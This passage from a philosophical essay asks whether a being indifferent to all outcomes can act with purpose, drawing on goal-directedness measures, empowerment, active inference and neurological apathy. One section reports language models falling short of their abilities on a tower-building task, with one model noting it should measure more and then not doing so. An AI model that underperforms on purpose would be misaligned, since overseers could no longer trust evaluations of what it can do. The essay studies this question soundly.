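Under a constant utility function, every policy has the same expected utility, so the prediction is always a random guess and the bracket is log(1/8) − log(1/8) = 0. Every policy therefore scores zero, even that of a pilot who has sailed to harbour 3 every day for thirty years. MacDermott and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that nothing can score above zero for a utility function it cannot affect, since its expected utility is also the same under every policy.

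They also define a version for when we don't know the utility function, which takes the highest score across a class of functions, such as all functions of where the boat docks. The pilot who always sails to harbour 3 now scores the full 3 bits, because a function that rewards only harbour 3 predicts her perfectly. The constant function is also in the class, but it scores zero, the lowest possible score, so including it never raises the result.

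When the utility function is left open, a totally indifferent pilot scores zero only if her choices are also random. If she picks each harbour equally often, no utility function predicts her choices better than chance. But she gets a positive score if habit makes her favour one harbour, even though she doesn't prefer it.

A small experiment shows the gap between the two versions widening as a goal becomes easier to satisfy. MacDermott and colleagues used a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top, and enlarged the goal region from one square to four. They scored an optimal policy each time:

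| Goal squares | MEG with the true reward function | MEG with the utility function left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When more squares will do, more policies succeed, so success is weaker evidence of aiming. But the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, and so looked as if it wanted those in particular. (In theory the open score should never be the lower one. In the first row it is, probably because the search for the best utility function can stop short of it.)

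The same thing happens to a pilot who would accept any harbour but always takes the nearest. An observer who didn't know how she ranked the harbours would conclude that she was strongly attached to the nearest one.

### What if the helm worked backwards?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes, roughly, that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because its fit is an accident and it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does count as an agent, since it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

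They also use a mouse as their example, but this one is on ice and ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If we change the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that is trying to get cheese will start choosing left, given enough trials to learn about the change.

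To find out what the mouse is after, we also have to cut some of the causal links between its choice, where it ends up and whether it finds the cheese. If finding the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would stop responding to how slippery the ice was. This suggests that it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. If an agent's choice had no effect on anything, it would stop responding to changes altogether.

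Suppose a mechanic reconnects the pilot's steering so that turning the wheel to port takes the boat to starboard, and tells her so. She will turn the wheel the other way if she wants to reach harbour 3, but if she is totally indifferent, the change gives her no reason to steer differently. She can turn the wheel as she always has, arrive somewhere else, and be no worse off by her own ranking.

The indifferent pilot does not qualify as an agent under the test because Kenton and colleagues assume that when several policies are equally good in all circumstances, an agent always uses the one that comes first in some fixed order. All policies are equally good for her, so she never changes hers. Without this assumption, she might turn the wheel differently after the repair for no reason, and an experimenter could mistake this for adaptation.

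But suppose she has already picked harbour 3 and, as in the last section, holds to her plan out of habit. When she learns about the repair, she turns the wheel the other way, because that is now how to get to harbour 3. She passes the test even though she ranks all the harbours equally. An experimenter who assumed that agents maximise utility would be right that she was steering for harbour 3 but wrong that she valued it. So if a being can settle on an end it does not want, this test can detect the end but not whether the being prefers it.

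Sometimes the adaptation happens outside the system we are testing. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with* the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, a ferry company might have drilled its pilot until she sailed to harbour 3 without thinking. If she would keep sailing there after the town had moved away, but the company would have trained her to go elsewhere if it had known about the move, then the company is pursuing a goal rather than the pilot.

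MacDermott and colleagues criticise the test because it gives only a yes or a no, and because its answer depends on which variables someone labels as "mechanisms", such as how the steering works. Whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on these labels alone. Their own measure avoids both problems, but it is based on how a system behaves in the conditions it has actually encountered, so it might not distinguish the rock from the firm.

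### Steering without caring, and caring without steering

These measures can mislead us in two ways. First, they can give a score above zero to a system that steers without caring where it ends up, as with the ball, the drilled pilot and the pilot who sticks to her plan out of habit. Whether this is an error depends on what we wanted to measure. If an agent only needs to act for a purpose, the pilot with the plan may deserve her score, but we would be wrong to infer from it that she cares where she docks.

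Even when someone does care about an outcome, she may score at least as high for something that isn't her goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a person can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, she will appear at least as goal-directed toward the nearer one. A pilot who wants only to sell her cargo, and can sell it only by docking at harbour 3, will therefore score at least as high for docking as for selling. MEG also gives the same high score to someone who always gets the worst outcome as to someone who always gets the best, because neither is likely to happen by chance.

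A measure can also miss a preference that someone never acts on. Suppose a pilot has longed for harbour 2 all her life, but her employer sends her to each of the eight harbours equally often, and she always goes where she is sent. Relative to her true utility function, she scores zero, the same as a totally indifferent pilot who picks at random. Kenton's test would miss her preference too, because it can identify a goal only if the goal affects what the agent does. To detect her preference, we would have to observe her when she is free to choose where to go.

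Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that behaviour alone is not enough to detect agency. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and a brain keeps its capacity for agency even when the body cannot carry out what it intends. The causal approach in *Agency from a causal perspective* deliberately excludes some such cases. Its definition of an agent covers only systems that act, so a completely paralysed person does not qualify.

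Kagan and colleagues propose classifying systems by how they process information. The simplest systems map inputs to outputs without memory. Others have internal states but transform information by fixed rules. In a third class, the rules themselves change as a result of what the system has done. Kagan and colleagues think only systems in this third class can be agents. A totally indifferent pilot would belong to it if years at sea had changed how she reads the waves. But this is only a necessary condition, so meeting it doesn't make her an agent.

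A single score may be the wrong measure of agency. *Agency from a causal perspective* lists eight dimensions, including how many options and how much influence a system has, how well it adapts and how coherently it pursues a goal. The indifferent pilot has as many options as any other pilot and as much influence over the boat. She falls short in adaptation, which a total score would hide.

### Telling inability from lack of effort in language models

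Failure is also ambiguous. If a pilot misses harbour 3, perhaps she wasn't trying, or perhaps she is a bad sailor. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best possible with its abilities − random).

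Each term is an average result. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, even if it did the task badly. In one task, models had to build the tallest tower they could from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but the measurements were noisy. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, and a model's measuring skill would allow it to reach 18 cm, but it reaches 17.4 cm. Its score is (17.4 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.8.

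To estimate each model's skill, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of the task separately. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three to five blocks and 30 runs per setting. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. All of them took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. Developers have since replaced all eight with stronger models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

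The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The first prompt improved its towers and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its abilities.

A low score doesn't show that a model is indifferent. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, and it may be giving up precision to do so. For an indifferent system, to which every tower is worth the same, the formula gives 0/0, as the Tileworld score did when every hole was worth nothing.

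Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal on a fully visible grid. It chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 78.7% of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

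The model pursued its goal less steadily when the grid contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key every time. With the door removed, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward it. In another grid, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Nothing in the task favoured that path, so this was a case for picking, and something other than the stated goal seems to have influenced the pick. Arghal and colleagues suspect an association learned in training, since keys usually mean progress in games. If the utility function is left open, MEG could easily count this tendency to collect keys as a goal.

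They then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified roughly 70–75% of the squares correctly, but located the model and the goal only approximately. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. So the model may often have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate representation of the grid.

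This is a promising way to find aims that can't be seen from behaviour alone, but the evidence is not yet strong. There are only four possible moves, so some mistaken moves would match the reconstructed grid by chance. When the researchers altered the model's activity in single layers, at the points where they had read it, its moves did not change, so they have not shown that the model uses the map they found to choose its moves.

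### Does agency depend on how we look?

All these measures require someone to make choices first, such as which outcomes to list or which utility functions to try. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from the account of minimal agency by Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four conditions, and argue that each depends on a prior choice:

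1. An agent must be separate from its surroundings. But if a person is using a stick, we can draw the boundary so as to include the stick or leave it out.
2. It must be the source of its own actions. Whether Kenton's test finds such a source depends on which variables we put in the causal model.
3. It must have a goal. But we can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, and a thermostat stuck at 20°C as having the goal of setting the room to 20°C. We need some further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
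4. It must adapt to its circumstances. If it always responds to the same input in the same way, we can call it adaptive because its output varies with the input, or fixed because the rule never changes.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame, and conclude that nothing is an agent except relative to one.

The third condition matters most for the pilot. A constant utility function fits any behaviour, so if we count it as a goal, she pursues it perfectly. If we don't, she has no goal unless we can find another. The result also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The drilled pilot has no goal of her own on Kenton's test, but we find one if we draw the boundary around her and the ferry company together.

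Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. One reply is that a quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A boat can have one speed relative to the water and another relative to the sea bed, but neither speed depends on anyone's opinion.

That reply would be stronger if we had rules for translating between frames, as physicists do for speed. Abel and colleagues admit they haven't yet precisely defined a frame or formally proved their claim. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which their examples don't establish. Assuming that a rock wants to roll downhill doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from gravity. But if we assume that a pilot wants to reach harbour 3, we can predict that she will turn the wheel the other way once she hears about the repair. On Dennett's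 view, that is a good reason to prefer a frame in which the pilot has a goal and the rock doesn't.

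## Can a system that favours no outcome still act with purpose?

A pilot who sails to harbour 3 out of habit may score well on a measure of goal-directedness, but she seems to have little purpose. Some simulated systems are a better test, because they find food, dodge predators and explore even though nobody gives them a destination and no particular end state is better for them than another. Whether they are really indifferent depends on what each design maximises.

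### Eight harbours, three bits

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a utility function that would suit any animal or robot. They noticed that chimpanzees seek status, people seek money, and good Othello players seek positions with many available moves. In each case, success brings more options. They called their measure of these options *empowerment*.

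They treat a system's actions as messages that it sends through the world to its own sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*).

*A* is a sequence of actions, and *S* is what the system senses afterwards. Their mutual information, *I*(*A*; *S*), is the average number of bits that the sensor reading gives about the actions. We calculate it for every probability distribution *p*(*a*) over the action sequences and keep the highest value.

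Suppose each of the pilot's eight courses reliably takes her to a different harbour. If she chose each course with probability 1/8, you could tell from the harbour where she docked which course she had taken, so her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the helm is jammed and she has only one course, her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. It is also zero if she has a hundred courses that all end at the same quay.

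Unreliable steering lowers the figure. If a current carries her to the next harbour clockwise half the time, she has 2 bits, because the best she can do is aim only for every second harbour, which gives her four choices whose results never overlap. Control that she can't perceive doesn't count. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *Empowerment* that a neurosurgeon might see you make a particular neuron fire, but you won't know that you control it if you never perceive any effect.

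Empowerment measures a capacity, regardless of what the pilot wants or whether she uses it. A totally indifferent pilot has 3 bits of empowerment, although her optimisation power is zero, and she would still have 3 bits if she never touched the helm. The maximisation in the formula scores her situation, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) emphasises that it doesn't predict what she will do.

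### Checking for false control

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* defines agency as making a difference to the future and uses empowerment to measure it. Such a measure could easily indicate agency where there is none, so the paper includes two checks.

In the first, a simulated system with only one possible action had 0 bits of empowerment over one, two and three steps, as expected.

In the second case, an outside schedule with two settings determined what happened next, and the system's actions had no effect. A correct model gave 0 bits of control, but a model that incorrectly treated the schedule as the system's own action gave 1 bit. The harbourmaster could make the same mistake if the tide carried a drifting boat to harbour 2 every morning and harbour 5 every evening. If he thought the pilot was choosing the harbour, he would credit her with 1 bit of control she didn't have.

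The paper also counts only actions that the system has the resources to take. If the pilot had enough fuel to reach only two of the harbours, the pilot's empowerment would be 1 bit. When the simulated system became better at carrying out its moves, its typical empowerment rose from 0.73 to 1.34 bits.

But empowerment is not a theory of goals, as the paper itself states. A system can have a lot of empowerment and still be aimless, like the indifferent pilot who has 3 bits but no destination. A system with little empowerment can also pursue one goal persistently. So making a difference may be necessary for acting with purpose, but it isn't enough.

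### Moving to where there are more options

We can design a system around the measure by having it move wherever its empowerment is highest. Klyubin and colleagues sum up the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

They calculated empowerment on an infinite grid where a system can step in four directions or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, wherever it starts. Adding a box that the system could push raised empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the system could also leave the box in different places. A fixed box lowered empowerment nearby by blocking some paths. Even without any instructions about boxes, a system that sought empowerment would therefore approach the movable box and avoid the fixed one.

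It would also avoid predators. Once something has eaten it, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero.

If the pilot always maximised her empowerment, she would stay in the middle of the bay and never dock. Suppose again that the eight harbours lie three hours away in eight directions, and count only the places where she could be docked three hours from now. From the middle of the bay she can reach all eight harbours, so her empowerment is 3 bits. From harbour 3 she can reach only harbour 3 and its two neighbours, so it falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

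Simulated systems do something similar. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) put an empowerment-seeking system in a set of rooms with food in the corners. The system kept many options open but used few of them, going back and forth between the middle of a room, where it could reach the most places, and the food it needed to keep moving.

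### Using the options

The same paper proposes an alternative called the *maximum occupancy principle*, which comes from Rubén Moreno-Bote's group in Barcelona. On this principle, a system tries to go through as wide a range of future actions and states as it can. It maximises

*V*(*s*) = E[ Σ γᵗ · (α · *H*(*A* | *s*ₜ) + β · *H*(*S*′ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)) ].

*H* is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The first term is the entropy of the system's choice of action at time *t*, and the second is the entropy of the state that follows. The weights α and β determine how much each term counts, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much the future counts. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that gives more credit for less likely steps, varies smoothly, and adds up from one step to the next.

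The system's objective has no term for survival, but the system avoids death because a dead system can do only one thing. Suppose that the pilot has eight safe courses every hour, and that α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.99. If she chooses among them with equal probability, she scores ln 8, or about 2.08, each hour. Her discounted total over all future hours is 2.08 / (1 − 0.99), or about 208. If she hits the rocks, her only remaining action is to lie there, which scores ln 1 = 0 every hour from then on.

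If a ninth course led onto the rocks, the best policy would make it about 10⁸⁹ times less likely than any of the others. This is because the probability of taking a course is proportional to exp(γ · *V*(*s*′)), where *s*′ is the state it leads to. With less foresight (γ = 0.5), she would choose the rocks for the sake of variety about once every 66 hours.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the principle with systems that they rewarded mainly for staying alive:

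| Simulated task | Maximum occupancy | Reward for survival |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, each with food in a corner | explored all four rooms | lingered around one food source |
| A mouse, a cat and one food source | lured the cat around an obstacle in either direction about equally often | circled clockwise up to 90% of the time |
| A pole balanced on a cart | swung the pole from side to side | held the pole nearly upright |
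| A four-legged robot | walked, jumped, spun and wandered far | often barely moved from the spot |

A lack of randomness does not fully explain why the rewarded systems were dull. In the four rooms, the researchers made the rewarded system act at random 45% of the time, the highest rate at which it still survived as long as its rival. A system that acted entirely at random starved before it had seen much.

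When its energy was low, the occupancy-seeking system went directly to the food with almost no variation, and once it had eaten it wandered again. Systems with less room to store energy ate more often. The system had no reward for eating, though someone watching might well say it was hungry. It went to the food because without food it would soon have no actions left to take.

In another simulation, the system could open a fence that confined a "pet". The fence was open about half the time when β was 0, but nearly all the time when β was 1, because a pet free to roam made the next state less predictable. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but that seems too strong, since anything else that moved unpredictably would have served the system just as well.

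### Searching for information

A third design comes from active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain both perception and action. On this theory, a system chooses the policy with the lowest *expected free energy*. In a form that *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) describes, the expected free energy of a policy π is approximately

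*G*(π) = −E[ln *P*(*o*)] − *I*(*S*; *O*).

The first term represents preferences. The distribution *P*(*o*) assigns high probability to the observations the system is set to favour, so a policy that leads to them has a low *G*. The second term represents information. *I*(*S*; *O*) is how much the system will learn about the hidden state of the world from the observations.

Now suppose the preferences are flat. If there are *N* possible observations, *P*(*o*) = 1/*N* for each, and the first term becomes −ln(1/*N*) = ln *N*. So

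*G*(π) = ln *N* − *I*(*S*; *O*).

Since ln *N* is the same for every policy, the policy with the lowest *G* is the one that yields the most information. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) states the same result in words.

For example, suppose the pilot doesn't know whether the shipyard at harbour 3 is open, thinks the chances are even, and can find out only by going there. She already knows everything about the other harbours. Going to harbour 3 would give her ln 2, or about 0.69, units of information, and going anywhere else would give her none. So she sails to harbour 3, although she doesn't mind whether the shipyard is open.

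Some versions of the theory do not reduce to information gain alone when the system favours no outcome. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) analyses a version in which expected free energy matches information gain only if the system's beliefs are exact and its policy fully determines what it will observe. Otherwise, the system also favours observations it can predict.

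*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares the designs directly on a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. The food came and went, and a system could detect whether a source was full only by standing on it. The active-inference system had equal preferences over all living states, but a strong preference against running out of energy.

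At its most decisive setting, this system spent 99.8% of its time at a single food source, drawn partly by the food and partly because observations were clear only at food sources. The researchers then chose a looser setting at which it lived about as long as the occupancy-seeking system. At that setting it travelled between the two sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 times for the occupancy-seeking system. The empowerment-seeking system, which could look only five steps ahead, also stayed near one source.

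### Is wanting options a preference?

These systems seem to act with purpose in at least a modest sense. If somebody moved the food and the occupancy-seeking system knew, its best policy would change, and it would go to the new place when its energy ran low, whereas a system acting out of habit would go to the old one.

It is much less clear that systems that maximise empowerment favour no outcome. Klyubin and colleagues call empowerment a utility function, and a system that maximises it ranks the middle of the bay above the quay. The system therefore has a preference about where to be, even if that preference has nothing to do with what is on the quay.

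The maximum occupancy principle is a harder case. When β = 0, its formula is the same as that of maximum entropy reinforcement learning, an existing technique, with the reward for every state and action set to zero. The system therefore has the same constant utility function as the totally indifferent pilot, plus a bonus for acting in varied ways, and all its apparently purposeful behaviour comes from that bonus.

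This bonus is an odd sort of preference. Suppose two channels lead to identical bays. A system that always takes the same channel gets no bonus, while one that takes each half the time gets ln 2. Someone who maximises expected utility and ranks the bays as equal would gain nothing by randomising. So no utility function that depends only on where the system ends up can reproduce its behaviour. The system's preference violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which total indifference satisfies.

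A defender could argue that the system is still indifferent between outcomes, because the bonus depends only on its acts, which don't count as part of an outcome. On this view, the system avoids sinking because sinking would end its acts, not because it minds sinking itself. Similarly, a pilot might refuse to lie without caring how things turn out.

However, being afloat with fuel in the tank is an outcome, and the system ranks it far above being on the rocks. It may do so only as a means to further action, but it still isn't totally indifferent. The one-euro test confirms this if we replace the euro with extra fuel, which lets the system roam further. The system has no favourite between two harbours that are exact mirror images, but it prefers one of them once we put extra fuel there. It was therefore indifferent between the original two, rather than having a gap in its preferences.

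The search for information is also a preference. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) notes that some researchers interpret the information term as the "value of information", a concept economists also use. To them, information is normally valuable because it could improve a later decision. By that standard, news about the shipyard is worthless to a pilot for whom every harbour is equally good, because it can't improve any of her decisions. If she sails there to find out anyway, she must want the knowledge for its own sake.

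These designs show that a system can act with purpose without favouring any particular final outcome, but they don't show that it could do so with no preferences at all. Similarly, a student who has no idea what career she wants may work hard for her exams so that she can decide later. She is indifferent or undecided about careers, but she cares a lot about having a choice.

### When every path is equal

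If the world is so uniform that every path offers the same number of options, such a system has no reason to favour one path over another for the options it offers. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that in open space with no obstacles, energy limits or dangers, maximising occupancy amounts to a random walk, in which every available step is equally likely. The system still has a preference, though, because it ranks wandering at random above walking in a straight line.

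Subtracting the logarithm of the number of available actions from the entropy reward removes the system's preference for staying alive. A living system that chooses evenly among nine actions then scores ln 9 − ln 9 = 0, the same as a dead one with a single action (ln 1 − ln 1 = 0). No state is now better than any other, so the system acts at random everywhere. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated such a system, it died very quickly.

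Mylonas and Moreno-Bote got an even worse result when they made death as preferred as any other state. At low and moderate levels of decisiveness, their active-inference system came to rank being nearly dead above being full of energy. They describe its behaviour at the lowest levels as random and self-destructive. This is probably because unclear observations added to its expected free energy at every step of its life, while death added nothing. A system that prefers all outcomes equally can therefore still favour death if another part of its design penalises living.

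According to Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) argues that active inference and maximum occupancy differ mainly in how they keep a system alive. Active inference uses an explicit preference, while maximum occupancy does it implicitly, by leaving a dead agent no actions to take. Removing either constraint also removes most of what looked like purpose.

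If every policy is exactly equal, the design no longer determines what the system does. This can happen in active inference when the preferences are flat and the system already knows exactly what each action will do, because it then has nothing to learn and nothing to prefer. Whoever writes the program must add a rule for breaking ties, such as choosing at random or taking the first action on a list. The pilot is in the same position once she has learned everything about her eight harbours. If she steers for harbour 5, she does so because of her tie-breaking rule and not because of any goal.

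Such a tie is also very easy to break. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave an active-inference system almost perfectly flat preferences, with only a tiny bump at the food, it went to the food and stayed there because it had no competing preference. A pilot with the faintest liking for harbour 3, and no other preference, might likewise sail there every day of her life. Anyone watching would mistake her faint liking for a strong one.

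## Can a living being stop caring about outcomes and remain an agent?

The simulated systems stayed alive only because their formulas were written a certain way, and they soon died when the researchers changed the relevant term. A bacterium finds food without anyone writing a formula for it. One explanation is that a living thing lasts only as long as it keeps doing certain things, so some outcomes are bad for it whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, perhaps no organism can be totally indifferent. But neurologists have seen people who lie in bed for days and might starve if nobody prompted them to eat.

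### Three conditions for minimal agency

Barandiaran and colleagues think that a system is a minimal agent if it meets three conditions. (Abel and colleagues counted four, because they treated adapting to circumstances as a separate one.)

1. It must mark itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to do so. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.
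2. It must be an active source of its interactions with its surroundings.
3. It must regulate those interactions by a standard of its own, so that it can fail. A planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature.

An agent doesn't have to power its own movements. Someone who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as someone who slips off it, moved almost entirely by gravity. But the diver used her muscles to go from standing to falling, and that is enough to make her an active source of what follows.

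Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Standard of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis that benefits it | yes | no | yes | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

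The third row is only about the tremor. They define agency for a particular interaction between a system and its surroundings, so the same person may be an agent when she reaches for a cup. If the tide carries a pilot to a safe beach, she is in the kitten's position, because she gets what her body needs without bringing it about.

### Parts that rebuild one another

A thermostat gets its standard from whoever sets the dial. To explain how an organism could have a standard of its own, some theorists appeal to physical constraints, which are structures that channel a process and stay the same while it runs. A water pipe is one, and so is an enzyme, which speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up.

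Pipes and enzymes both wear out. Water doesn't repair the pipe it flows through, so a plumber has to. In an organism, however, the constraints maintain one another. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, call this mutual dependence *closure*. An organism is closed only in this sense, because its parts still need energy and matter from outside to rebuild one another.

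A bacterium swimming toward sugar shows how this works:

1. Its membrane holds its contents together and lets sugar in.
2. Its enzymes break down the sugar, which releases energy.
3. The cell uses the energy to make new enzymes and patch the membrane. It also uses some to turn its flagella, the long filaments that drive it through the water.
4. The flagella take it to more sugar.

The bacterium steers by changes in the sugar concentration around it. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium tends to keep going. If the concentration is falling, the bacterium is more likely to tumble and set off in a new direction, so on average it ends up where there is more sugar. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it has no access to its own movement through space. It can detect only a concentration that varies as its flagella turn.

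If the flagella stop and the sugar nearby runs out, the enzymes and the membrane will decay with nothing to replace them, and there will soon be no bacterium. These facts suggest an argument against total indifference in living things:

1. An organism lasts only while its parts keep rebuilding one another.
2. Some conditions allow this and others stop it.
3. So some outcomes are better for the organism than others, by a standard that comes from its own organisation.
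4. An organism that is an agent regulates what it does by this standard.
5. So no such organism is indifferent to everything that could happen.

Mossio and Bich (2014) defend the part of the argument that leads up to step 3. They argue that an organism whose parts maintain one another determines itself, and that this self-determination gives purpose a basis in nature. They suggest that biological norms and functions have the same basis.

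### Needing something and caring about it

But needing something is different from caring about it. A hunger striker needs food but refuses it. A patient under a general anaesthetic needs oxygen but probably has no attitude to it. Step 3 shows that some outcomes are better *for* the organism. Step 5 follows only if the organism also *ranks* them as better, which the argument doesn't establish.

Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for minimal agents because both describe a condition that is necessary or desired. This is harmless for deciding whether a bacterium is an agent, but it matters a great deal when we ask whether a being could be indifferent, because a hunger striker needs food without desiring it.

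Someone could reply that, for a bacterium, caring is just regulating its behaviour by what it needs. That may be right, but a bacterium could instead regulate its behaviour by a signal that usually accompanies what it needs. Suppose a chemist adds a sweetener that sets off the cell's sugar detector but has no food value. If the detector alone controls the flagella, the bacterium will swim toward the sweetener and starve. Barandiaran and colleagues seem aware of this, since the bacterium in their list is one whose swimming depends on its metabolism.

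Even if the reply works for bacteria, it doesn't rule out a totally indifferent pilot. Her kidneys would keep balancing her salts even if she ranked every outcome as equal. Barandiaran and colleagues allow agency at several levels in one creature, including its metabolism, immune system and brain, so the pilot's body would still have minimal agency at several levels. That doesn't settle whether *she* is an agent when she turns the helm, because that is a different interaction.

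They also don't think that an agent has to be alive. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk uses this point to argue that a group of people can be an autonomous agent. Habits might qualify too, if they depend on one another and die out when nobody exercises them. The pilot's habits of steering, checking the wind and reading the chart might keep one another going in roughly this way. If so, they would set a standard that she could fall short of, even though she wouldn't mind.

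The biological argument does place a limit on her. If she never eats, she will die and her agency will end. But a living being can go without acting on its needs for a while, and for much longer if somebody else looks after it.

### People who do nothing until somebody asks

Some people stop caring about outcomes after damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that connect to the areas controlling planning and movement. The neurologist Dominique Laplane first described the condition in 1981, as Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* recounts. He called it a loss of psychic self-activation, and many researchers now call it auto-activation deficit. The causes include strokes, carbon monoxide poisoning and, in Laplane's first patient, a wasp sting.

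Mr M., a normally energetic man, dived into his swimming pool on a hot day, took a few strokes and stopped. He sank to the bottom and realised he was drowning, which didn't trouble him. He knew a few kicks would take him to the surface, but he couldn't quite bring himself to make them. Then his daughter jumped in to save him, and when he saw her he swam up. He told his family he just hadn't wanted to swim any more. Over the next few weeks he began to spend whole days in bed without getting bored, and his wife thought he would have starved without her. Doctors found two large tumours, one of them pressing on his basal ganglia.

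Patients like this can still feel hunger and pain. One young woman's parents left her in the shade on a beach while they went for a walk. When the sun reached her, she felt the heat but stayed where she was for several hours and suffered second-degree burns. A retired police officer never asked for food, even after a day without any, and ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites.

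When someone asks these patients to do something, they can usually do it about as well as before. They get dressed, answer questions sensibly and pass intelligence tests, as long as the examiner keeps urging them on. The effect of the urging soon wears off. If you ask what they were thinking about during hours of silence, they often say "nothing".

The bacterium regulates its own feeding, whereas Mr M. stayed in bed even though he needed food and could feel hunger. By Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, he was not the agent of his own feeding in the weeks when he ate only because his family prompted him, or at least he was only one part of a system that included them.

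### Squeezing for money

One explanation is that these patients no longer value anything. Another is that they value things much as before, but valuing something no longer gets them to act. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) tests these explanations against each other.

The researchers compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit, all with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, with 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication for it. This was a demanding comparison because Parkinson's depletes dopamine in the same region and often causes apathy too. Everyone squeezed a handgrip in two tasks. In one, the researchers told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they could win various sums of money, and the amount they won depended on how hard they squeezed. Electrodes measured skin conductance, which rises as people sweat and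 so indicates emotional arousal.

People with Parkinson's disease and patients with auto-activation deficit responded similarly when told how hard to squeeze, and their skin responses to the sums on offer were also similar. But the patients with auto-activation deficit, unlike those with Parkinson's, did not vary their force according to how much money was at stake.

These patients could squeeze harder, and larger sums seem to have affected them, but the money made no difference to their effort. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards. With only 13 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference in skin response, which is at best indirect evidence of a preference. Still, the result fits the second explanation better than the first.

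From the grip measurements in the money task alone, we might have concluded that the patients were indifferent between a small sum and a large one. They resemble the pilot who longs for harbour 2 but never gets to act on it, except that the obstacle is in their own brains.

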